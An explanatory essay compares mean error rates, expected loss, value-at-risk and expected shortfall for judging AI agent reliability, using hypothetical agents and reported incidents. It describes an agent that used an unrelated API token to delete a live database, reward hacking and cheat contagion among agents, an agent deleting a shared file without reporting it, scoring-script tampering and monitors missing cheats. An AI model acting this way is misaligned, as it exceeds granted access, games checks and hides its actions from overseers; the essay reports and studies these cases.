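# Tail risk measures versus mean error rates for judging the reliability of AI agents

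## From single errors to a loss distribution, and five ways to score it

An AI agent is a software system, now nearly always built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions and not just by producing text. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, change bookings and sometimes move money, and they want to know beforehand how reliable an agent is. The usual measure is the error rate, which is the share of attempts that go wrong. Other measures also account for the size of the losses that errors cause. They include the average loss over all attempts, the losses in the worst few attempts, and an upper limit that the loss cannot exceed. People in banking debated much the same choice when they had to state the risk of a portfolio, and two of the measures below come from them.

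Two measures can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, so the choice of measure matters. An agent that rarely makes errors can still be more expensive to employ than one that makes them more often, if its few errors are bad enough.

### Agents, runs and errors

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 scientists, developers and officials, defines an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". It might create files, do things on the web or hand parts of the job to other agents. The lack of oversight makes errors more harmful, because an agent acts on its own wrong answers, while a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. People therefore have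 less chance to step in before an agent causes harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final state. Engineers often call this a "trial", as in Anthropic's testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The final state is the state of the world, not the agent's last message. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome of the run is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also treats the agent as the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. Changing either one produces a different agent, with different errors.

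Most tests grade each run as a pass or a fail. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test for coding agents, uses real bug reports from public software projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the failing checks without breaking others, and the score is the share of solutions that pass. Because a model's outputs vary, an agent's result on the same task may differ between runs, so testers repeat tasks and report rates.

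A failure in this sense may cause no loss. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a test with simulated customers, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer would have. Other failures cause large losses, but a pass-or-fail score counts every failure equally.

### One deletion, and what it might have cost

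On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* follows the account that the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted afterwards. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can make mistakes safely. It hit a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a chunk of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do that it needed an API token, a short digital key that proves a program has permission to act, and it found one in an unrelated file. The storage turned out to hold the live database. A single call to Railway, lasting nine seconds, deleted the database and, as far as Crane could see, the backups too.

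PocketOS's customers lost reservations and new signups, and some could find no record of people who were arriving to collect cars. Crane's team began rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and email. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway then restored the data.

How bad was this error? It depends to a surprising degree on things that had nothing to do with the agent's reasoning. Railway's side of the story, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, has several of them. A person who deleted the same storage from Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent went through the API, an older route, where deletion ran at once and had no undo. The token it had found gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered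 narrower tokens that cover one project or one environment; a token for the staging environment alone should not have reached the live storage at all. On the other side of the ledger, Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the ordinary backups had only come to look unavailable in the dashboard. Without any of those copies the company would have been left with whatever it could rebuild by hand. (Railway has since put the 48-hour delay on API deletions as well.)

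The mistaken deletion caused an outage of more than a day for a business and its customers. The same error could have wasted a few minutes of a developer's time if the storage had held only test data, or it could have been reversed with a click on "undo". It could also have permanently destroyed the company's records.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk, varies its test scenarios along six features of this kind: the intensity of the harm, its scale, how susceptible the target is, how much other systems depend on it, whether anyone is overseeing the action, and whether anyone can reverse it. PocketOS fared badly on nearly all of them, though the action turned out to be reversible. The researchers criticise existing safety tests for often reducing an agent's behaviour to a final verdict of safe or unsafe.

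Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that an OpenAI employee built to hand out its own cryptocurrency token, tried to send a stranger 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* valued the transfer at roughly $250,000. At the same price, the intended gift was worth about $250. Sending the right amount to the wrong person would also have been one error in one run, but it would have cost a thousandth as much.

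Even here, measuring the loss requires judgment. Few people were trading the token, and the recipient could reportedly sell the haul for only about $40,000. The estimate for PocketOS depends on when it is made, because the loss looked permanent on the evening of 24 April but not a few days later. Anyone scoring agents by loss has to settle such questions first and choose a unit. Dollars are convenient, but hours of outage or number of customers affected would also work, as long as the unit is the same for every agent compared.

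### Loss, distribution, quantile, tail

The loss of a run is the harm caused by what went wrong in it, measured in the chosen unit, and is zero if nothing went wrong. Severity is the size of the loss given that an error occurred. An agent that rarely errs can therefore have a high average severity but a low average loss.

Nobody knows the loss of the next run in advance, but we can hope to know the loss distribution, which lists every loss a run could produce and its probability. For a typical agent, most of the probability is on zero loss, a little is on small losses, and very little is on large ones. The distribution depends on both the agent and its setting. Railway's new 48-hour delay, for example, changed the loss distribution of every agent with access to a Railway account, even though the models stayed the same. The total loss over a month or a year of runs also has a distribution,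 but totals behave differently, so for now we consider only single runs.

A quantile is the loss at a given position when a large number of runs are sorted from smallest loss to largest. The 99% quantile is the loss 99% of the way along, so 99% of runs have a loss that size or smaller. The median is the 50% quantile.

The tail is the far end of the line, where the rare, large losses are. People choose how much of the line to count as tail, commonly the last 5% or 1%. A tail is heavy if very large losses are likely enough to dominate the total.

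### The five measures

In the definitions below, L stands for the loss of a run and P for probability.

The mean error rate is the share of runs that contain an error, regardless of how severe the error is. It equals one minus the success rate, so an agent with a 95% success rate on a leaderboard has a mean error rate of 5%.

The expected loss is the average loss per run, computed by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the products. Multiplying the mean error rate by the average severity of an error gives the same number and is often easier. An agent that errs in one run out of fifty, at an average of $300 per error, has an expected loss of $6.

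Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a quantile of the loss. At level 99% it is the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least 99%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, note that essentially all banks and their regulators had adopted it as best practice by 2001. They describe VaR as the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases, so it stays the same however large the losses beyond that minimum are.

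Expected shortfall (ES) measures what they thought was a more natural quantity, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. To estimate it from data, they sort the outcomes and average the worst 1%. Many papers, especially in machine learning, call it conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved that the two names refer to the same quantity, provided it is defined carefully.

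The care concerns distributions with jumps, where many runs share exactly the same loss. Agents with a few standard kinds of error have distributions like that. Suppose the tail is to hold a share p of all runs, say p = 1%, and let v be the VaR at the matching level. Written for losses, their definition comes to this:

ES = [ (sum of loss × probability over all losses above v) + v × (p − P(L > v)) ] ÷ p

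The first term covers all losses worse than v. If those don't fill the whole tail, the second term fills the rest with losses of exactly v. Dividing the sum by p gives the average. Acerbi and Tasche label both measures by the size of the tail, so their 1% level is what most other writers call 99%.

A worst-case bound is either a limit that the loss cannot exceed, such as a hard cap on what an agent may spend, or a proven ceiling on the probability of a stated catastrophe, such as at most a one-in-a-million chance per run that the agent deletes the customer records. The largest loss observed in testing is not a worst-case bound, since the next run may be worse.

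### Agents A, B and C

Three hypothetical agents do the same job equally well when nothing goes wrong. Their errors come in two sizes. A small error costs $100, roughly the price of having someone notice the mistake and redo the work, and a large one costs $100,000.

Agent A errs in 5% of runs, and every error is small. Agent B errs in 1% of runs, with 0.99% of all runs costing $100 and 0.01% costing $100,000. Agent C also errs in 1% of runs, but 0.999% of all runs cost $100 and 0.001% cost $100,000.

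Percentages this small are hard to hold in the head, and whole runs are easier. Picture 100,000 runs of each agent in which every outcome turns up exactly as often as its probability implies. (A real batch would scatter around these counts.)

| In 100,000 runs | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without loss | 95,000 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Runs that cost $100 | 5,000 | 990 | 999 |
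| Runs that cost $100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Total loss | $500,000 | $1,099,000 | $199,900 |

All the scores can be calculated from this table. The error rate is 5% for A, which made 5,000 errors in 100,000 runs, and 1% for B and C, which each made 1,000 errors in the same number of runs.

The expected loss is the total loss on the bottom line divided by 100,000, which gives $5.00 for A, $10.99 for B and just under $2.00 for C. Multiplying the error rate by the average severity gives the same result. B's average severity is $1,099,000 divided by 1,000 errors, or $1,099, and 1% of that is $10.99. The ten large errors account for $10 of B's expected loss, and the single large error accounts for half of C's.

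The 99% VaR is the smallest loss that at least 99% of runs do not exceed. Only 95% of Agent A's runs (95,000) lose nothing, but none loses more than $100, so its VaR is $100. Agents B and C each have exactly 99% of their runs (99,000) at zero, so their VaR is $0.

The 99% ES is the average loss over an agent's worst 1,000 runs. Agent A has 5,000 runs that each lose $100, so its ES is $100. Agent B's worst 1,000 runs are all of its errors, large and small, which total $1,099,000 and average $1,099. Agent C's worst 1,000 runs are also all of its errors, which total $199,900 and average $199.90.

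At the 95% level, the tail contains 5,000 runs. Agent A has exactly 5,000 errors, so its average stays at $100. Agents B and C have only 1,000 errors each, so the other 4,000 runs in their tails have no loss. B's average drops to $1,099,000 ÷ 5,000 = $219.80, and C's to $199,900 ÷ 5,000 = $39.98.

The maximum is $100 for A and $100,000 for the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
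| Mean error rate | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $5 | $10.99 | $2.00 |
| 99% VaR | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 99% ES | $100 | $1,099 | $200 |
| 95% ES | $100 | $220 | $40 |
| Maximum loss | $100 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The maximum represents a capped worst-case bound here. It gives B and C the same score, though B causes the large loss ten times as often. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would separate them. If the limit were one $100,000 loss in 20,000 runs, C would pass with one in 100,000, and B would fail with one in 10,000.

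B and C have a 99% VaR of $0 only because exactly 99% of their runs are free of loss, which just meets the condition "at least 99%". If B erred in 1.01% of runs instead, its VaR would jump to $100, the same as A's. B's VaR is also $100 under a definition that requires "more than 99%", or one that takes the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases, since the smallest loss among B's worst 1,000 runs is $100. In their 2002 paper, Acerbi and Tasche discuss this situation, distinguishing a lower and an upper quantile, and concede that no definition of VaR is the obvious one when the two differ. At the 98% level, every definition gives a VaR of $100 for A and $0 for the others. Acerbi and Tasche's formula for ES gives $1,099 for B at the 99% level whether v is $0 or $100.

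The 95% ES can go wrong in a different way. A common shortcut defines ES as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula for rewards, where the bad tail is the low end. The shortcut works when outcomes vary continuously, but it fails for Agent B at the 95% level. The VaR there is $0 and every run has a loss of $0 or more, so the "tail" includes all 100,000 runs. The result is the ordinary expected loss of $10.99, whereas the average over the worst 5% is $219.80. The same paper also gives a second formula, an optimisation over possible thresholds, which produces the correct result. Anyone computing the 95% ES for agents with many loss-free runs should sort the losses and average the worst 5%, or use a formula that handles ties at the VaR.

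### Where the order turns over

B's mean error rate is a fifth of A's, and its 99% VaR is also lower, but A does better on the other three measures. B's expected loss per run is more than twice A's, its 99% ES is eleven times A's, and its maximum loss is a thousand times A's. A buyer who compared only success rates, 99% for B and 95% for A, would choose B and lose an average of $5.99 more per run.

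A has the lower ES at every level. If the tail holds 5,000 runs or fewer, A's average loss in it is $100 and B's is at least $219.80. A larger tail contains all the errors of both agents, so ES is $500,000 for A and $1,099,000 for B, each divided by the same number of runs.

The VaR comparison depends on the level. Up to 95%, both agents have a VaR of $0. Above 95% and up to 99%, A's VaR is $100 and B's is $0. Above 99% and up to 99.99%, both are $100. Above 99.99%, B's VaR rises to $100,000 while A's stays at $100. B therefore has the lower VaR only between 95% and 99%, and the usual choice of 99% is the upper limit of that range.

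Agent C, built as a harder case, has the same error rate, 99% VaR and maximum loss as B, and differs from it in only nine runs in 100,000. Those nine runs are enough to change how C ranks against A. C has a lower expected loss than A, $2 per run against $5, but a higher 99% ES, $200 against $100. Both rankings are correct. C's losses are lower in total but all fall within 1% of its runs, while A's are spread over 5%. Expected loss averages over all runs and so reflects C's lower total, whereas 99% ES averages over only the worst 1%, where C's losses are concentrated.

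Widening the tail to the 95% level reverses the order again, because C's ES falls to $40 and A's is still $100. If the tail holds k runs out of 100,000, with k between 1,000 and 5,000, A's average loss over the tail is $100 and C's is $199,900 ÷ k. These are equal when k = 1,999, which is a level of about 98%. C has the lower ES below that level, and A does above it. Two analysts could therefore agree on every number in the loss distribution and on ranking by expected shortfall, yet recommend different agents because one uses the 95% level and the other uses 99%.

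The crossing point also depends on the cost of a large error, which is usually the figure people know least about. If C's one large error cost $200,000 instead of $100,000, the crossing point would fall from 98% to 97%. At $400,100, C's expected loss would equal A's at $5. Above that, A is better than C on expected loss and on ES at every level, even though C's success rate is still 99% and A's is 95%.

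## The case for the mean error rate

The reversals among Agents A, B and C all come from a few errors that cost a thousand times as much as the rest. Many deployments have no such errors, and in many others nobody can estimate the cost of an error. In both situations, the mean error rate is a better choice than these three examples suggest.

### Cheap to grade and quick to settle

A tester computing an error rate needs to know only whether each run passed, and doesn't have to estimate the loss from an outage like PocketOS's or choose a unit of loss. A hospital and a car rental firm would assign different losses to the same wrong booking, but a 95% success rate means the same thing to both if the tasks and pass mark are the same.

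Estimating the error rate also takes fairly few runs. If an agent errs with probability p in each of n independent runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time. For Agent A, with p = 5% and n = 1,000, the interval is plus or minus 1.4 percentage points. For Agent B, at 1%, it is plus or minus 0.6, so 1,000 runs of each are plenty to tell the two apart. Telling 5% from 4% takes more than 3,000 runs of each. Estimating average loss takes far more runs. B has about a 90% chance of making no $100,000 errors in 1,000 runs, and a tester who saw none would estimate its expected loss at about $1 when it is really $10.99.

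The formula assumes that runs are independent, and they often aren't. Testers usually run each task several times, and runs of the same task tend to end the same way. With m runs per task and a correlation of r between their outcomes, n runs carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If 1,000 runs consist of 200 tasks run five times each, and r is 0.5, they are equivalent to 333 independent runs, and the interval for Agent A widens from 1.4 points to 2.3.

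Agents that can see each other's work are much less independent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could get past an automated check by cheating on the task, which is called reward hacking. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on isolated agents could therefore be badly wrong for a team of the same agents, however many runs it was based on.

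Someone also has to decide what counts as an error. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its own ability at chess in an environment that also contained a strong chess program. The model used the program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, the model used the program in none of five attempts. The test was small, but the measured rate changed because of one paragraph in the instructions.

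Graders also miss errors. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to search agents' reasoning and actions for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. A monitor that misses one error in five would measure a true error rate of 5% as 4%, and extra runs wouldn't correct that.

All of these difficulties also apply to expected loss and the tail measures, which further require assigning a loss to every error.

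### When errors cost about the same

If every error causes the same loss, s, then an agent with error rate p has an expected loss of p × s. Since s is the same for every agent, ranking agents by expected loss gives the same order as ranking them by error rate, and nobody needs to know s.

The tail measures can't reverse that order either. If every error causes the same loss, s, the 99% VaR is zero for an agent that errs in 1% of runs or fewer, and s for any other agent. The 99% ES rises with the error rate up to 1%, then stays at s. Agents with error rates of 2% and 5% would therefore have the same VaR and the same ES. The error rate is more informative here because, together with s, it determines the whole loss distribution.

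The agent with the lower error rate also has the lower expected loss, even if its average error costs somewhat more. How much more it can cost depends on the ratio of the two error rates. Agent A errs five times as often as B or C, and its average error costs $100, so either of them has a lower expected loss than A if its average error costs less than $500. C's average error costs about $200, which is under that limit, but B's costs $1,099. A buyer who has only error rates can still ask whether errors by the agent with the lower rate could plausibly cost five times as much on average. They probably couldn't if the agent sorts support tickets or drafts replies for a person to check.

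### Christiano's low-stakes argument

A more general argument for relying on averages comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) tries to isolate a part of the problem where developers need not anticipate rare disasters. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may do badly for a while when it meets something unfamiliar, but retraining corrects it before much damage accumulates.

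His formal version has three quantities. T is the number of decisions the system makes. ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, meaning the largest difference in expected value between two possible outputs, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. k is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from an earlier one. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, within a constant factor of ρ × k × √T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks as the system makes more decisions.

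If ρ = $100, k = 50 and the constant is one, the bound over 10,000 decisions is $500,000, or $50 per decision. Over a million decisions it is $5 million, or $5 per decision. But if one decision can cost $100,000 instead of $100, the bound after a million decisions is still $5,000 per decision, which is too high to be reassuring. Christiano therefore says the bound is meaningful only when ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

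Proofs of bounds like this one require a convex loss function, roughly a bowl with a single bottom, so they don't cover neural networks, whose loss functions aren't convex. Christiano argues that something similar should hold for neural networks anyway, but says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

Christiano's argument gives the error rate only limited support, because average performance in that argument means average value, which corresponds to expected loss. The low-stakes condition caps the cost of an error, but errors below the cap can still differ in cost. If they cost anywhere from $1 to $100, the agent with the lower error rate may still have the higher expected loss. The cap also limits the extra loss from choosing the wrong agent. If no error can cost more than $100, an agent that errs in 1% of runs has an expected loss of at most $1 per run, so a buyer who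 chose it on its error rate alone would lose at most $1 per run more, on average, than with another agent.

For agents, the condition most often fails when they have write access, meaning permission to change files, records or accounts. One irreversible action can make ρ large. PocketOS lost its live database in nine seconds, too quickly for any retraining schedule to help. Slow detection can make k large even when each error is small. If an agent enters 10,000 wrong prices overnight and each loses $100, it has done $1 million of damage by the time anyone looks. Christiano's condition also requires the correction process to be safe from quick corruption, and an agent threatens that process if it can alter the logs, tests or backups that people use to catch its errors.

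Many agents with write access still meet the condition. A coding agent that edits files meets it if a person reviews the changes before they go live and version control can restore the old files. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions lowers ρ without changing the agent, and so does a spending limit on purchases. A deployment should be judged by how much the agent could destroy before somebody notices and stops it.

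Christiano also warns that, even where the condition holds, things can still go very wrong in thousands of small steps if people can't understand what each step does. An error rate wouldn't reveal this, because the graders would mark those steps as passes.

### Succeeding every time

A success rate of 95% sounds high until someone depends on the agent repeatedly. Pass^k, said "pass to the k", is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. It is much stricter than the similar-looking pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If attempts are independent and equally hard, pass^k is the success rate multiplied by itself k times:

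| | Agent A | Agents B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error rate | 5% | 1% |
| Success in one attempt | 95% | 99% |
| Pass^8 | 0.95⁸ = 66.3% | 0.99⁸ = 92.3% |

Over eight attempts, A has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one error, while B and C each have about a one-in-thirteen chance. The gap of four percentage points on a single attempt has grown to 26.

Real errors usually cluster on particular tasks, which changes the result. Suppose A always fails on the same 5% of tasks and never on the others. Its error rate is still 5%, but its pass^8 is now 95%, higher than the 92.3% that B scores with errors spread evenly. So pass^k can reverse a ranking by error rate even without considering severity. It favors agents whose failures are predictable, which is partly justified because a company can avoid giving an agent tasks it knows the agent will fail.

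Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, applied this idea to 18 models. Their test has 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each original question is grouped with three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led at 92.4%.

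Much of that drop is multiplication, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed 88.5% of the time. The errors also cluster. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, so a buyer whose tasks involve no images should expect a different result. The prompts aren't a sample of ordinary work either, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. They tested single answers rather than agents so that the scores would reflect the model and not the tools around it.

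However large k is, pass^k records only whether something went wrong. B and C have the same pass^8, although B causes ten times as many $100,000 losses.

### A league table of cheating

The same is true of the most recent public ranking of agents. On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, so it covers one kind of error, not all failures. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the results.

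| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rates in the table show that the top and bottom models behave very differently, without requiring readers to agree on how bad a cheat is. The order of models ranked next to each other is less certain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, and its upper end almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

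In one cheat that Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A run in which an agent tampers with a scoring script, which might harm nobody outside the test, also counts as cheating and adds the same amount to the rate.

### Whether a low rate implies fewer disasters

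Defenders of the error rate reply that skill and care probably prevent small and large errors alike, so an agent that errs less often should also cause fewer disasters, which would make the rate a usable proxy for tail risk. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported a version of this claim alongside Gray Swan's results. If the claim is right, buyers will seldom meet an agent like Agent B.

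There is some evidence that minor and serious misconduct within a model have a common cause. In August 2026, Anthropic found that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to worse kinds of misbehaviour, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). This doesn't establish that, of two models on sale, the one with the lower mean error rate has fewer severe errors.

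Other results cast doubt on the reply. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of agents that use tools, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. It suggests that training suppresses cheating only when an honest solution is within reach. If so, a low rate on easy tests may be least informative about the difficult work where errors are likely to do serious harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a related worry at AISI that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more harm, so the damage could grow while the rate stays constant.

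Gray Swan's own results are also evidence against ranking models on a single scale from careless to careful. Gemini 4 models cheat more than the leaders do, but two of them, Argon and Carbon, were best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. InternetUA reports their chance of being compromised over 15 different attacks as 2.3% and 2.5%. Because the models rank differently on cheating and prompt injection, it is hard to trust either rate as a proxy for something nobody measured.

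People give a good agent harder tasks and wider permissions because it rarely errs. Its error rate may stay low while the harm from each remaining error grows.

User reports show that the severity of errors varies widely. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 40.7% of them and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Agent B, with 1% of its errors large, is therefore plausible. But nobody has verified the complaints, people are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance, and the collection doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. It can't show whether agents with lower error rates have fewer severe errors per run.

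A proper test of the mean error rate would give a range of agents the same tasks and permissions, and grade every error by severity. If severe errors per run fell steadily as the overall rate fell, even on harder tasks, the rate would be a fair guide to which agent is safer. If the two fell in proportion, a buyer could also estimate the frequency of severe errors from the overall rate. The rate would be a poor guide if agents with clearly lower rates repeatedly had as many severe errors as the others, or more. Testers must compare severe errors per run rather than the share of errors that are severe, because that share rises when an agent eliminates only its trivial mistakes, even though the agent is no more dangerous.

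## The case for expected loss

A tester who has graded every error by severity can average the cost of all errors over all runs instead of only counting the severe ones. By this measure, Agent A does better than Agent B, losing $5 per run compared with $10.99, even though A makes errors five times as often. Agent C does better than both, losing just under $2 per run.

### Losses that add up

A company that uses an agent many thousands of times loses roughly the number of runs times the expected loss per run. If it cares only about the total, it should choose the agent with the lowest expected loss. This reasoning suits a large company with many modest risks better than a small one that a single loss could ruin, and it fails if losses are so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite.

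Expected losses also add across tasks and agents. A company that plans 10,000 runs of Agent A and 2,000 of Agent C next month can expect to lose $50,000 from Agent A and $3,998 from Agent C, or $53,998 in all. The sum is correct even if the two agents tend to fail at the same time, since correlated errors change the spread of the total loss but not its average. VaR does not add this way. One run of Agent B has a 99% VaR of $0, but the 99% VaR of 100 runs together is above $0, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of them goes wrong.

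The same property lets a company split an agent's expected loss by type of error and see where spending would reduce it most. B's $10.99 consists of $0.99 from small errors and $10 from large ones. Suppose one engineer can halve the number of small errors, and another can add a delay to deletions that makes every large error reversible at no cost. Halving the small errors nearly halves B's error rate and saves about 50 cents per run. The delay saves $10 per run but doesn't change the error rate, because the agent still makes the same mistakes.

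Expected loss is in dollars, so a company can also subtract it from the value of the agent's work. If each run saves $8 of somebody's time, A is worth $3 per run after losses and C about $6, while B loses $2.99. The company couldn't have learned from any error rate that B isn't worth using.

The same comparison applies to human review. If checking a run costs $20, checking all of B's runs costs more than the errors do. But suppose B makes large errors only when it deletes something, it deletes something in 1% of runs, and a reviewer always catches the large errors. Then reviewing those 1,000 runs in every 100,000 costs $20,000 and prevents $1 million of losses.

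### "Times" or "and"

For a single kind of error, expected loss is probability times severity. Engineers used this formula long before anyone applied it to AI. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, multiplies an event's yearly probability by its damage in euros to get a risk in euros per year. Researchers who apply the formula to AI agents credit it to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which grew out of work on nuclear power and other hazards.

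Crediting Kaplan and Garrick with the formula is odd, because they rejected it as a definition of risk. They found "risk is probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". They objected that multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, when these are "clearly not the same thing at all". Aven (2010) lists expected loss and Kaplan and Garrick's version separately among the definitions of risk in use.

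Their own definition starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet of the scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the set of all the triplets. For Agent B the set has two triplets, one for a small mistake (0.99%, $100) and one for a large mistake (0.01%, $100,000).

Analysts can use such a list to draw a risk curve, which shows the probability of losing at least a given amount. Agent A's curve is at 5% for amounts up to $100 and at zero beyond that. B's is at 1% up to $100, then at 0.01% up to $100,000. A's curve starts higher but B's extends further, so they cross. Kaplan and Garrick drew a similar pair for two designs and remarked that the risks clearly differ, but that it is hard to say which is bigger.

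Expected loss ranks A and B by the area under each curve. For A that is 5% of $100, or $5. For B it is 1% of the first $100 plus 0.01% of the remaining $99,900, or $10.99. Kaplan and Garrick knew that one could reduce a curve to a number this way, with or without a utility function to make large losses count for more, but they thought doing so involved "a great loss of information". They preferred to show people both curves and ask whether the better one was worth its extra price.

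They didn't think a single curve was enough either, because the probabilities are uncertain, so they proposed drawing a family of curves to show how confident the analysts were. They also wanted every list of scenarios to include an "other" category for scenarios nobody had thought of. Analysts have to estimate its probability using judgment and the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. It is easy to overlook a scenario in which an agent finds a stray key and wipes live storage through an old API, and leaving it off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

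A defender of expected loss can accept that the curve describes the risk better than its average does, but a buyer choosing between two agents whose curves cross still needs some rule. Kaplan and Garrick themselves held that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only together with the costs and benefits of the choice that carries it. An expected loss in dollars is easy to compare with those costs and benefits.

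### The Princeton reliability study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) brought the product of probability and severity into agent testing, as part of a wider attempt to measure what success rates leave out. The Princeton University group tested 15 models released over 24 months on two existing benchmarks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, is the predecessor of the τ²-bench test mentioned earlier and simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The group kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

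Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that failed at random in a fifth of calls, and with changed data formats. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. They computed twelve metrics in four groups from these results.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same mix of actions, the same order of actions and similar costs | Outcomes often differ between runs; agents choose similar actions but vary the order |
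| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when formats change and when instructions use other words | Most models cope with faults and new formats; rewording still trips many of them |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score combining the two | Confidence matches success better than it used to; on GAIA it separates right from wrong answers no better |
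| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are | Recent models break rules less often; severe violations are rare but still occur |

The outcome metric for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

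The overall reliability score, an average of the first three groups, rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to solve a task and doesn't always pick the same one.

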